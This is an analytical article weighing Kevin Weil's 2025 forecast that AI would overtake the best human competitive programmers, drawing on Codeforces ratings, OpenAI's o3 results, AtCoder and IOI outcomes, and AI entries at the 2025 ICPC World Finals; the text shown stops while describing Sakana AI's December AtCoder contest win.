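# Kevin Weil's forecast that AI would surpass the best human competitive programmers in 2025

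## What Weil predicted, and on what grounds

In March 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, predicted that AI would become better than humans at competitive programming that year and that humans would never retake the lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a more guarded version of the prediction in Tokyo about six weeks earlier. Both men pointed to how quickly OpenAI's models had climbed the rankings of competitive programmers.

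### Contests and ratings

Competitive programming is a sport in which contestants write programs to solve problems within a time limit, usually a few hours, and software scores the results. In an algorithmic contest, every problem has an exact answer. A contestant might have to count the routes through a network under some constraint, with a program fast enough to handle hundreds of thousands of junctions. The judges run each program against hidden tests, and a program that fails any of them earns little or nothing. A heuristic contest sets one optimization problem that is too hard to solve exactly, such as packing awkward shapes or scheduling deliveries. Contestants submit the best approximation they can find, and the highest score wins.

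Codeforces is a website that hosts algorithmic contests, and its regular contestants each carry a rating, a number that rises after a good result and falls after a bad one. The site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, describes the method as a version of the Elo system, familiar from chess, that copes with many participants at once. The chance that contestant A finishes above contestant B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

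P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of finishing ahead of the other. A lead of 200 points gives the stronger contestant about a 75% chance, and a lead of 400 points about 90%.

After a contest, Codeforces adds up these probabilities to find each contestant's expected place. Before one round in 2015, the user tourist, rated 3503, had an expected place of about 1.7, and the user Petr, rated 3029, had one of about 11. The site then takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places, finds the rating that would have made that mean the expected place, and moves the contestant's rating halfway towards it. A small correction limits rating inflation.

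A rating therefore measures standing among the people who enter Codeforces contests. It does not measure skill at designing or maintaining software. A program that has never entered a contest has no rating, so OpenAI had to estimate its models' ratings by simulation.

### The answer on Overpowered

Weil made his forecast on Overpowered, the YouTube show of the YouTuber Tanmay Bhat and Varun Mayya, chief executive of Avalon. The episode came out in March 2025, no later than the 16th, when Business Today published the fullest press transcript, *'Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as...'*.

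According to Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil*, Weil made the forecast while answering a question from Mayya about when functional code would realistically be automated. Mayya cited a prediction, which he attributed to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, that 99% of such code would be automated by 2027. (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly given a shorter timeline, with AI writing essentially all code within about a year.) Weil replied that at the current rate he would be surprised if it took until 2027. He explained that good code takes some reasoning, so models that reason better will also code better. He then went through the world ranks of OpenAI's recent models in competitive programming, which led him to the forecast.

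According to Business Today's transcript, Weil said, "I think this is the year that, at least by competitive coding benchmarks ..." He compared the moment with computers overtaking people at multiplication 70 years ago and at chess 15 years ago, though IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. He then repeated the claim, saying "This is the year that AI gets better than humans at programming forever" and that there was "no going back".

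Outlook Business quotes Weil slightly differently. Its version has "the competitive coding benchmark", in the singular, and ends at "AI becomes better", before the word "forever". The singular would suit a forecast about one measure, presumably the Codeforces rating, since the ranks he gave were based on it, while the plural could also cover other contests. Neither version names a contest that AI had to win.

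In the first half of his answer, Weil limited his claim to competitive coding and added "at least", but a few seconds later he dropped both limits and spoke of programming in general. He said AI passing humans "at software" mattered far more than AI passing them at chess, because people can create anything they want with software, and he looked forward to a world in which nobody needs to be an engineer to do so. The contest ranks could not support this much larger claim. He thought people would still have a role, because choosing which problems to solve would still matter and workers would increasingly act as managers of "AI employees".

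Headlines exaggerated Weil's broader claim about automation. Business Today said that AI would soon surpass human coders, and its title put the automation of coding earlier than 2027. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, likewise reported a prediction about human coders in general. The show itself had exaggerated first. Its title, as reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, was *OpenAI CPO Reveals Coding Will Be Automated THIS YEAR*, and the accompanying description said Weil predicted that coding would be "fully automated" in 2025. In the transcripts, he says that automation will come sooner than 2027 and, separately, that AI will lead in competitive coding in 2025. The show's title combines the subject of the first claim with the date of the second. Weil is partly responsible for the confusion, because he answered a question about automation with evidence about contests.

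### What Altman said in Tokyo

Weil had probably heard much of the argument before. On 3 February 2025, he and Altman were the two guests at a University of Tokyo event with students and university leaders (UTokyo GlobE, 2025), where Altman gave a similar account of OpenAI's progress. He said the company's first reasoning model (a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering) had ranked about one millionth among the world's competitive programmers. A later one had reached the top 10,000, and the newest, o3, announced in December but not yet released, was 175th. "I think our internal benchmark is now around 50," Altman said, "and maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year."

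This prediction is narrower and weaker than Weil's. It concerns first place in a ranking, is qualified by a "maybe", and leaves open what happens afterwards, whereas Weil said "forever".

Altman was less careful elsewhere in the same session. dev.ua's *Sam Altman told students that trying to beat AI is like trying*, which draws on a report by Business Insider, reports that he told students they would not be better than AI at mathematics, programming or physics, and that competing with it on "raw horsepower" was hopeless: "That's over. Maybe this year." The University of Tokyo's *UTokyo hosts OpenAI's Sam Altman for talk event with students* (2025) gives the same message in milder words. Altman treated the overtaking as certain but only guessed at its timing, so he and Weil may have differed less in their beliefs than in their willingness to name a year, as Weil did.

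### The ranks against OpenAI's own paper

Weil put o1-preview at one millionth, o1 at 1,000th and o3 at 175th, and said that successors in training were "already better". He and Altman agree on o1-preview and o3 but differ by a factor of ten on o1. The ranks can be checked against OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025), which gives estimated Codeforces ratings and percentiles among the site's contestants.

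The percentiles allow a rough conversion into ranks. If 175th place corresponds to the 99.8th percentile, the leaderboard has about 87,500 people. Because the percentile is rounded, the true number could be anywhere from 70,000 to about 117,000. The last column of the table applies the 87,500 estimate to the other models, assuming that Altman's two unnamed models were o1-preview and o1.

| Model | Rank according to Weil | Rank according to Altman | Estimated rating | Percentile | Rank implied by the percentile |
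|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1258 | 62nd | about 33,000 |
| o1 | about 1,000 | about 10,000 | 1673 | 89th | about 10,000 |
| o3 | 175 | 175 | 2724 | 99.8th | 175 (by assumption) |

Altman's number for o1 is consistent with the paper's results, but Weil's is not. A rank of 1,000 would require a rating close to the 99th percentile. The nearest system in the paper, o1-ioi, reached a rating of 2214, at the 98th percentile. It is a version of o1 with extra training on programming problems and an elaborate procedure for choosing among its answers.

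The millionth place cannot come from this leaderboard, which has fewer than a million places. Weil said that the world has 30 to 40 million programmers, so a model in millionth place would be in the top 2 or 3%. But o1-preview beat only 62% of Codeforces contestants. The starting rank thus seems to count all programmers, most of whom never enter a contest, while the top ranks count active competitors. Among active competitors, the rise began at roughly 33,000th place. That is still a remarkable rise for a few months' work, but it is about one-thirtieth of the rise both men described.

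### How OpenAI arrived at a rating

OpenAI estimated these models' ratings from past Codeforces contests, not live rounds. It used 12 contests from the division for stronger contestants, held between December 2023 and August 2024. All took place after o3's training data cut-off, and a search found no sign that the model had seen the problems. OpenAI ran o3's programs on each problem's full set of tests, calculated where the resulting score would have placed it among the human contestants, and found the rating that made those placings most likely. To check the method, the researchers applied it to human contestants and got their known ratings back.

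In the simulation, o3 could make ten submissions per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed the full tests. Human contestants see only the results of preliminary tests during a contest. This difference probably helped o3 a little, though its first submission was correct on most of the problems it solved. Codeforces also awards more points for faster solutions. Because a model can work on every problem at once, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the humans who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts, instead of scoring its actual speed. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, o3's actual speed on a very large cluster of chips would have produced a higher rating.

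The amount of computing used for each answer matters more for what the rating means. o3 produced 1,162 candidate programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function ranked them to decide which to submit. On one problem from the last contest of 2023, only 6 of the 1,162 candidates were correct, yet the system ranked a correct one first. Somebody who asked o3 for a single answer to that problem would nearly always have got a wrong one. The rating of 2724 therefore measures o3 combined with a great deal of test-time compute, the computing power used while a model works on a problem. This is a legitimate way to compete, since human contestants may also think as hard as they like, but the phrase "the 175th best competitive coder in the world" leaves out how much computing the result took.

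The only live contest in the paper was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly individual competition for secondary-school students. o1-ioi had ten hours to solve six problems, with up to 50 submissions for each, the same limits as the human contestants. It generated 10,000 candidate solutions for each part of a problem and scored 213 points out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile. OpenAI later ran a newer version of o3 on the same problems with the same submission limit, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal line of about 360. When Weil spoke, OpenAI had published one middling live result and several very good retrospective ones, all in algorithmic contests.

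The paper concludes that the models "nearly match the best humans in the world", but its appendix says that the very best competitors "remain much stronger than o3" and solve more than 85% of the problems in the contests they enter. Going by the table of individual results, o3 solved 73 of 102, or about 72%. Codeforces rates the difficulty of problems on the same scale as it rates people. Problems rated 3000 or above separate the top of the leaderboard from everyone else, and o3 solved three of the 24 and none of the ten rated 3500.

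### From 175th to first

A drop from one millionth to 175th makes the remaining step look like a formality. Ratings give another picture. OpenAI had put o3 at 2727 when it announced the model in December 2024, three points above the later paper, and the highest human rating was then 3985, the bar that Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* set for bettors on its prediction market. The gap is 1258 points. Dividing by 400 gives 3.145, and 10 to the power 3.145 is about 1,396, so the formula gives o3 a chance of

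1 / (1 + 1,396) ≈ 0.0007

of finishing above the top human in a given contest. That is about one contest in 1,400.

The exact figure is not very reliable, because Elo formulas work best between contestants with fairly close ratings, and an odd set of problems could produce an upset more often than that. Its order of magnitude is still informative, and o3 also trailed other top programmers by a wide margin. On the leaderboard of February 2025, preserved beside a post by the Codeforces user sugarfreemints, tourist was first with 3985 and jiangly second with 3814, while two people shared ninth place with 3392. o3 could expect to finish ahead of either of the two in ninth place about once in 47 contests. Ratings spread out near the top, so a few dozen places there can span as many points as tens of thousands of places further down. o1-preview was 2727 points below the best human, and o3 had closed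 1466 points of that gap, a little over half.

Weil's best reply would have been that OpenAI's models had been improving quickly. GPT-4o, its main model before the reasoning models, came out in May 2024 and had a rating of 808, at the 11th percentile. By December OpenAI had o3 at 2727, a rise of more than 1,900 points in seven months. Gaining the remaining 1,258 points over the next twelve months would have required a much slower pace. Altman's remark that an internal model already ranked around 50th, if accurate, suggests that progress had continued into the new year. The paper gives another reason to expect further gains: performance had improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, and OpenAI could buy more of both.

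It was reasonable to doubt how far the trend would continue. Some of the gain came from switching from models that answer immediately to models that reason first, a change a company can make only once. Some came from choosing better among many attempts. Discarding programs that failed the public tests and then applying the full selection procedure raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2214 without further training. But selection helps only when at least one candidate is correct, and on most of the hardest problems none of o3's 1,162 candidates was. To reach the top, the next models had to find solutions that o3 never found. The results from 2024 made first place by the end of 2025 a reasonable bet, which is roughly what Altman's "maybe" means. They gave much less support for "forever", which rests on the comparison with multiplication and chess and on the assumption that machines will keep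 improving while people stay at roughly the same level.

### Four parts of the forecast

Weil's sentence combines a measure, a human standard, a deadline and a claim that AI's lead would be permanent, and he could be right about some of these and wrong about others.

Weil's measure was competitive coding benchmarks. In the narrow sense, this means an estimated Codeforces rating like the ones behind the ranks he gave. Such an estimate is imprecise at the very top, because a model that finished first in every simulated contest would fit any sufficiently high rating equally well. The measure could also include live championships and perhaps heuristic contests, for which OpenAI's paper had no results.

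The human standard has to be the best competitors. If "humans" meant ordinary contestants, the forecast was already true when Weil made it, since by OpenAI's estimate o3 outranked 99.8% of the people on Codeforces. "The best" could mean either the person with the highest rating or whoever wins on the day. The second is harder to beat, because a model could outperform tourist and still lose the contest to someone else who did unusually well.

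The clearest part of the forecast is its deadline, since "this year" ended on 31 December 2025. It is unclear whether a model counts if the public cannot use it. Weil and Altman evidently thought it does, because o3 was unreleased when they cited its rank, and the 50th place Altman mentioned belonged to an internal system.

A win in 2025 would show that AI had taken the lead, but not that the lead was permanent. Only later contests, with the strongest humans and models working on the same problems, could show that AI had kept it.

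## The case that the forecast failed: AtCoder, the IOI and the ratings

Four months after Weil's forecast, OpenAI entered a model in a live final against some of the world's best competitive programmers, and a human won. In August five secondary-school students outscored another OpenAI system. The forecast ran to the end of December, so neither result could settle it, but there is also some evidence that humans still led on the hardest algorithmic problems at that point.

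### The heuristic final in Tokyo

The Japanese contest site AtCoder invites the 12 people with the best results of the previous year to each division of its World Tour Finals. It held the heuristic final on 16 July 2025. AtCoder had announced on Codeforces that the event would include a "Humans vs AI" exhibition match, and that OpenAI was sponsoring the event and had made the AI (atcoder_official, 2025, *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement*).

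The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) gave contestants ten hours for a single problem. They could resubmit without penalty but had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, which allowed about 120 at most. Edwards (2025) reports in *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* that all competitors, including OpenAI, had to use identical hardware from AtCoder. This rule presumably applied to the machines that ran the contestants' programs. It can hardly have covered the chips that ran the model, since a large reasoning model needs far more computing power than a contestant's workstation has.

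The problem, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*, takes place on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Between 10 and 100 robots stand on it, each with its own destination, and a program has two seconds to plan how to get them all there in as few operations as possible. Before the first move, the program divides the robots into groups and may add walls anywhere, but it can't change the groups or walls afterward. Each operation moves one robot or one group one cell up, down, left or right. A robot stays put if a wall or another robot is in its way.

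Moving the robots one at a time is easy but slow. A random starting cell and a random destination are about 20 steps apart, so an average case of 55 robots would take around 1,100 operations. A group command can move dozens of robots at once, but only in the same direction, and their destinations are all over the grid. A robot that runs into an added wall stops while the rest of its group moves on, so well-placed walls let one series of commands take different robots to different places. There are far too many combinations of walls, groups and commands to search them all, so contestants had to invent a method that finds good ones quickly.

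To score a plan, AtCoder counted its operations and added 100 for every cell between a robot's final position and its destination. It then compared the total with the lowest any contestant had achieved on the same grid. The lowest total earned a billion points, and a total twice as high earned half a billion. The final ranking came from 2,000 grids, so a perfect score was two trillion.

OpenAI's model worked for the full ten hours without human help. It started strongly, briefly lost the lead, caught up and was then passed at the last moment, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), in Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, reports that the model led for most of the day. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho and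 used to work at OpenAI, overtook it. He wrote afterwards that "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)" and that he was "completely exhausted", having slept little during three days of contests.

Dębiak scored 1,812,272,558,909 points, about 91% of the maximum, and the model scored 1,654,675,725,406, about 83%. His total was about 9.5% higher. Edwards called the victory narrow, which describes the late change of lead better than the final gap. Edwards counted ten other human finalists behind the model, as did heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), while Understanding AI implies that there were eleven.

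This is good evidence that the best human was still ahead in July on this kind of problem. The format should have suited a machine fairly well. AtCoder supplied a generator for practice grids, so contestants could test ideas as often as they liked between submissions, and every small improvement raised the score. A model can keep doing that for ten hours without tiring. OpenAI's sponsorship is no reason to doubt the result, because any favour to the sponsor would have helped the side that lost. But this was one contest with one problem, and a different problem might have produced a different winner.

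An OpenAI spokesperson told Edwards that, as far as the company knew, this second place was the first time an AI had made the top three of a premier coding or mathematics contest. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the Japanese company's agent came 21st in an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest in May, with about 1,000 human participants. The field in Tokyo was much stronger. Weil had given AI until the end of December, so the defeat in July showed only that it had not taken the lead yet. But AtCoder holds this final once a year, so there would be no rematch before the deadline.

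### The algorithm final the next day

AtCoder held its algorithm final on 17 July, with five problems in five hours. A match there would have tested the forecast more directly, because the ranks Weil quoted came from algorithmic contests. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's models "weren't good enough to compete" in that division.

AtCoder's own pages suggest that OpenAI almost certainly did not compete in the algorithm division in 2025. The announcement of the heuristic final had promoted the match against AI, but AtCoder (2025) announced the algorithm final without mentioning one. The contest page, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025), lists OpenAI only as a sponsor. That page alone is weak evidence, since the rules page for the heuristic final does not mention the match either. But when OpenAI did enter the algorithm division a year later, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals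 2026 Algorithm* (2026) advertised the match prominently and offered an extra 600,000 yen to any finalist who beat the AI and came first.

The AtCoder pages give no reason for its absence. AtCoder also ran an unrated copy of the contest alongside the final, with no restrictions on AI use, but hid the standings. If anyone entered a model there, the public cannot see how it did.

Weakness is the most likely explanation, given a later remark by Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on OpenAI's reasoning models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), he said on the livestream of the 2026 algorithm final that six months earlier OpenAI could not have solved most of the final's five problems. The best human solved three. If Minaiev was right, OpenAI's system would probably have lost the same contest around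 the turn of the year, when Weil's deadline passed.

The remark has weaknesses as evidence. Minaiev was estimating during a broadcast, about problems that were hard even by AtCoder's standards, and because his system was winning, he had some reason to stress how far it had come. It may still be the best single piece of evidence for the sceptics, because he knew what the earlier systems could do and his estimate concerns the end of 2025, whereas the contest defeats date from the summer.

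### Behind five students at the IOI

OpenAI next entered its system in the online track of the IOI in August 2025, under the same five-hour time limit and cap of 50 submissions as the students. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI said that it placed sixth when ranked with the 330 human contestants and first among the AI entrants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025).

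Coverage stressed that the score was worth a gold medal, which the olympiad gives to roughly one contestant in twelve. A gold-level score can therefore be well below the winner's. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025* lists OpenAI's system with 533.29 points out of 600 and the winner, Hengxi Liu, with 591.23. Both earned full marks on three of the six tasks. Most of the gap came from two others, on which the system scored 65 and 75.29 while Liu scored 91.23 and 100.

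A system that trails five students at the olympiad has not surpassed the best human competitive programmers. Some contestants are among the strongest of any age, but the olympiad is open only to secondary-school students, so even a win would have left older competitors unbeaten.

The improvement on the previous year was nevertheless very large. In 2024 o1-ioi reached the 49th percentile with special training and an elaborate procedure for selecting answers. In 2025 OpenAI's system reached the 98th percentile without any training specific to the olympiad. It used several general-purpose reasoning models, and another model and a simple rule picked which answers to submit. The strongest of the reasoning models had just reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI entered it unchanged. The gain therefore came mostly from better models rather than from engineering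 for one contest, which made further progress before December more likely.

### The hardest problems

Placings show how far behind a model was but not what it was bad at. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built the *LiveCodeBench Pro* benchmark to investigate this, in response to reports that language models already outperformed elite human programmers. They took problems from Codeforces, the IOI and the ICPC, the world championship for university teams, and kept adding new ones because solutions to old ones may be in a model's training data. A team of olympiad medalists labelled every problem by the kinds of algorithm it required and examined the models' failed programs line by line.

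The best model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones. The models did well on problems where the main difficulty was writing a long program correctly, but badly on those that needed a subtle idea or careful case analysis, and they often justified wrong answers with confidence. Zheng and colleagues concluded that high scores came largely from precise implementation and tool use, and that the models did not reason better than people.

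Their test was stricter than a contest in two ways. Each model had one attempt at a problem, whereas o3 had earned its Codeforces rating with many. The models also had no external tools, so they could not run a program before submitting it. Human contestants do that all the time, and OpenAI had trained o1 to do it too. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes how o1 compiles its code, checks it on test cases and refines it within a single answer. A model that tests its own work competes much as people do, so it seems wrong to discount a good result because the model used tools.

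However, more attempts would not have been enough for the models to solve the hardest problems. Even with all its candidate solutions, o3 had failed on nearly all of the hardest Codeforces problems. That record fits the medalists' diagnosis, because extra attempts and a compiler help catch small mistakes but are much less useful for supplying a missing idea.

These results, including the score of zero, are good evidence of what models could do in mid-2025 but poor evidence of what they could do by December. In September, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at that year's ICPC World Finals, 11 of them with its first answer, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The ICPC is one of the benchmark's three sources of problems.

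### First place by rating

On the strictest reading of the forecast, some AI had to have a higher Codeforces rating than any human by 31 December 2025.

The prediction site Manifold, where people bet with play money, had a question on almost exactly this. It would resolve to yes if any AI laboratory announced and verified a rating above 3985, the top human rating. The question used o3's simulated rating as the existing AI record, so a new simulated rating would presumably have qualified too.

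A model rated 3985 would have been level with tourist and had about a 73% chance of finishing ahead of jiangly, the next human on the February 2025 leaderboard. The question's threshold was also fixed, so if tourist's rating had fallen, a model could have become the highest-rated competitor in the world without meeting it.

Bettors put the chance of success at 69% in January 2025 and 68% in April, so Weil's forecast in March seems not to have moved the odds. A second market, Manifold's *Top score on codeforces by an AI model*, covered the best AI score at the end of the year and accepted reliable reports about unreleased models. In April its bettors gave a 69% chance to a score of 4000 or more and only about 1% to a score below 2750. Both markets were small, apparently with three bettors on the first and 28 on the second, so the odds are weak evidence of informed opinion. They do show that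 some people regarded the top Codeforces rating as the natural test well before the results were in, so critics did not invent that standard afterwards.

No laboratory appears to have announced a rating above 3985 by the deadline, so by this test the forecast failed. This may be partly because laboratories had found better ways to show progress. An estimated rating was useful to OpenAI when its models had hardly competed in live contests, but by the autumn the company could point to its ICPC result. In December, Sakana AI could point to first place in a regular AtCoder heuristic contest. A system might have been capable of such a rating without any laboratory announcing it. But if Minaiev was right about what OpenAI's system could do at the turn of the year, it probably still could not have earned a rating above every human's.

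## The case that it came true: the ICPC World Finals and a December contest win

AI lost to humans in July and August, but it won two contests before Weil's deadline. On 4 September 2025, an OpenAI system solved every problem at the ICPC World Finals, which no human team did. On 14 December, an agent built by Sakana AI won an AtCoder heuristic contest against more than 800 people. The September result is much stronger evidence for the forecast because it came at a world championship in the kind of programming that Weil's ranks measured.

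### The contest in Baku

Each team at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) has three students and one computer, so the students have to decide who writes which program and when. At the 2025 finals in Baku, Azerbaijan, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 algorithmic problems.

Teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve, with ties broken by the lowest total time. For each solved problem, the judges count the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission and add 20 for every earlier submission they rejected.

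St. Petersburg State University came first on the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025), with 11 problems solved. It solved its eleventh, Problem G, on the third attempt with two minutes left. The University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University solved ten each, another 14 teams solved nine, and the median team solved six.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat (2025), the company said it had competed in the contest's "onsite AI track" with the same five hours as the students. It submitted programs to the same judging system, which assessed them at the same time and in the same way as the students'. Since teams are ranked first by the number of problems they solve, no time penalty could have put the system behind St. Petersburg.

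This was a much better test than the simulations behind o3's rating. The problems were new, the contest was live, and nobody had to estimate where the score would have placed. The score was also perfect, so a stronger human team could have solved the problems faster but could not have solved more of them. In a Codeforces thread started by the user jonathanirvings, one commenter said the contest was, as far as they knew, the first major competitive programming event at which AI had outperformed every human present.

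### How OpenAI's system chose its answers

The system combined two general-purpose reasoning models, GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model. OpenAI said it had trained neither specifically for the ICPC. Both models received the same problem PDF as the students and wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model selected which ones to submit. According to Willison, Ahmed El-Kishky, who led the research, later confirmed that the models could compile and test their programs in a closed environment but had no internet access.

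The system's first submission was correct on 11 of the problems, and the hardest took nine submissions. It therefore had eight rejections, compared with ten for St. Petersburg, which solved 11 problems. The University of Tokyo was more accurate than either, with one rejection across the ten problems it solved.

In an interview reported in *How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World's Best Coders* (Crouse, 2025), El-Kishky said that both models attempted the problems several times. The experimental model could therefore discard bad programs before submitting one to the judges, so a correct first submission may not have been its first attempt. OpenAI's statement does not give the number of candidate programs, so the computing power behind the result is unknown.

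El-Kishky also said that GPT-5 was faster but weaker, and that the experimental model solved the last problem on its second attempt. That seems to conflict with the nine submissions in OpenAI's statement, but the counts would agree if GPT-5 made the first seven. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) also suggests this, since it reports that the experimental model solved the problem after GPT-5 had struggled with it.

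GPT-5, which the public could already use, supplied correct programs for the other 11 problems, as many as the human champions from St. Petersburg solved. A subscriber might not have matched that score with GPT-5 alone, because a more powerful model was selecting its good answers. In one anecdote from the Codeforces thread, a commenter complained that the public version had recently failed for more than 40 minutes on the opening problem of a round for stronger contestants.

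### Google's ten problems

Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, describe several copies of the model working on each problem. Each copy proposed a solution, ran code to test it, and then improved it using what all the copies had tried. Gemini competed remotely under the organizers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students.

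It solved eight problems within 45 minutes, by which time the eventual champions had solved four. It solved two more within three hours and never solved the remaining two. Google reported a total time of 677 minutes, which would have ranked second among the university teams. The University of Tokyo, the best of the university teams that solved ten problems, needed 1,116 minutes.

Google's post does not say whether the total includes the late start or the penalties for rejected submissions, but Gemini would place second either way. According to a commenter in the Codeforces thread, Gemini made 17 submissions for its ten problems, so it had at most seven rejections, worth 140 minutes. Adding ten minutes to each solved problem for the late start would add another 100. The total would then be 917 minutes, still well below Tokyo's.

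Gemini's result would not have fulfilled the forecast, because second place is still behind the best human team. Google was also fairly modest about how Gemini compared with individuals. Lin and Cheng write that a similar version performed as well as the world's top 20 competitive programmers in internal tests on the 2023 and 2024 finals. The case that Weil was right therefore depends on OpenAI's result.

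### The problem no team solved

Gemini solved Problem C within the first half hour. OpenAI's system also solved it, but none of the 139 teams did. In the problem, liquid flows from a factory through a network of stations and ducts into reservoirs, and the task is to set the ducts so that all the reservoirs fill as quickly as possible. A duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings. The copy of the problem in *All ICPC entries* allows up to 10,000 stations and 20,000 ducts but at most three reservoirs, and the limit on reservoirs makes Gemini's solution practical.

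Filling all the reservoirs takes as long as filling the slowest one. If they are the same size, the goal is to maximize the smallest flow into any of them. This is awkward to do directly, because opening a duct that helps one reservoir may take liquid from another.

Gemini began with an easier problem. It gave each reservoir a priority, meaning the value of a litre delivered there, and looked for the setting that delivers the most total value. It could find that setting by working upward from the reservoirs. A duct that splits its liquid among several places is worth the average of their values, weighted by the share each receives. A station is worth as much as its best duct and should send everything through it. A single pass through the network therefore finds the best setting for any given priorities. This is dynamic programming, a method that solves small parts of a problem first and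 reuses the answers.

The remaining question is which priorities to use. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the flows into the three reservoirs, and let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be their priorities, which are never negative and add up to 1. A weighted average is never below the smallest of the numbers in it. The best total value is therefore at least as large as the best possible smallest flow, whatever the priorities. The minimax theorem, a classic result of game theory, adds that for the least favourable priorities the two are equal:

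max over settings of min(f₁, f₂, f₃) = min over priorities of [max over settings of (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃)]

A network with one station, two ducts and two reservoirs shows how this works. The first duct sends everything to reservoir A, and the second sends 40% to A and 60% to B. With priority w for A and 1 − w for B, the first duct is worth w and the second is worth 0.4w + 0.6(1 − w), or 0.6 − 0.2w. The larger of these two values is lowest at w = 0.5, where both equal 0.5. So the smaller of the two reservoirs' flows can be at most half the liquid. Sending one-sixth of the liquid through the first duct and the rest through the second achieves this, with half going to each reservoir.

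For larger networks, Gemini had to search for the right priorities. The best total value, plotted against the priorities, forms a bowl with a single lowest level, so a program can find the bottom without trying every combination. It compares two points inside an interval, discards the third of the interval that cannot contain the minimum, and repeats. Because the three priorities add up to 1, the program only has to choose two of them, so Gemini put one such search inside another. Each search takes about 35 rounds, testing two points per round, to narrow a priority to one part in a million. Together, the nested searches make roughly 4,900 passes through the network. With 20,000 ducts, that is just under 100 million duct calculations, which a fast program can do in seconds.

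Each step of the solution is standard, and the difficulty is in seeing that they fit together. A few months earlier, the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark had found that models lacked this kind of idea, so the solution is good evidence that they had improved where they were weakest. It is weaker evidence that Problem C was too hard for people, because only four teams submitted a solution, once each, and most teams may have preferred to spend their time on problems that looked easier.

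### Which problems people solved

Problem C is the only problem on the ICPC scoreboard without an accepted human solution. Some reports say that no human team solved the problem on which OpenAI's system needed nine submissions, but they probably confuse that problem with C. The next hardest for the students were G, which two teams solved, and B, which eight solved. St. Petersburg solved both. The National University of Singapore also solved G, on its first attempt, though it finished 25th overall.

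In its statement, OpenAI does not say which problem was hardest, but it was evidently not C. Commenters in the Codeforces thread who had seen the company's results wrote that its system solved C before L, an easy problem that 138 teams solved, and that OpenAI credited GPT-5 with solving C. The problem GPT-5 failed must then have been one that at least two human teams solved, and G is the most likely candidate.

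The odd order made one commenter suspicious, because a contestant would normally do the easy problems first. Another replied that the system could have worked on all 12 problems at once, which would also explain why its submission times were so close together. In the interview Crouse reported, El-Kishky said the contest included problems that were hard for people but fairly easy for AI, and others where the reverse was true. So a perfect score does not mean the system was better than the students at every kind of problem, though it did solve everything they solved.

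### What the organizers confirmed

According to a note at the end of Google's announcement, the ICPC confirmed that Gemini's solutions were complete and accepted, but its review did not cover Google's "system, processes, or underlying model". Bill Poucher, the contest's executive director, congratulated Google on "gold-level results".

The ICPC's page on OpenAI's entry, as quoted in the Codeforces thread, described the system as solving all 12 problems "under ICPC oversight" without being limited by the "more restrictive Championship environment". One commenter suspected this might mean OpenAI had easier conditions than Google. The quoted passages do not explain what the oversight involved or which restrictions did not apply to OpenAI. One obvious difference is computing power, since each student team had one computer.

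The organizers' confirmation is therefore enough to establish that the submitted programs were correct, but the public has to rely on the companies for the claim that the models wrote and chose them without human help. Both companies had people with the skill to help, including Minaiev at OpenAI and Petr Mitrichev, one of the best-known competitive programmers, whom Google thanked for his insights. There is no evidence that anyone intervened, and in Google's case it is unlikely, because few people could have supplied eight correct solutions in 45 minutes.

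### Sakana AI's win in December

The ICPC result did not show whether AI could win heuristic contests, where Przemysław Dębiak had beaten OpenAI's model in July. On 14 December 2025, 17 days before the deadline, Sakana AI's ALE-Agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, finishing ahead of 804 human participants. ALE-Agent is a program that directs other companies' language models.

Contestants had four hours to write a program that plans the growth of an apple business. Some machines produce apples, others build those machines, and others build the builders. The program has to decide which machines to upgrade, and in what order, over 500 steps. Upgrades higher in the chain take longer to produce gains, but those gains compound, so choosing what looks best at each step can lead to a poor final result.

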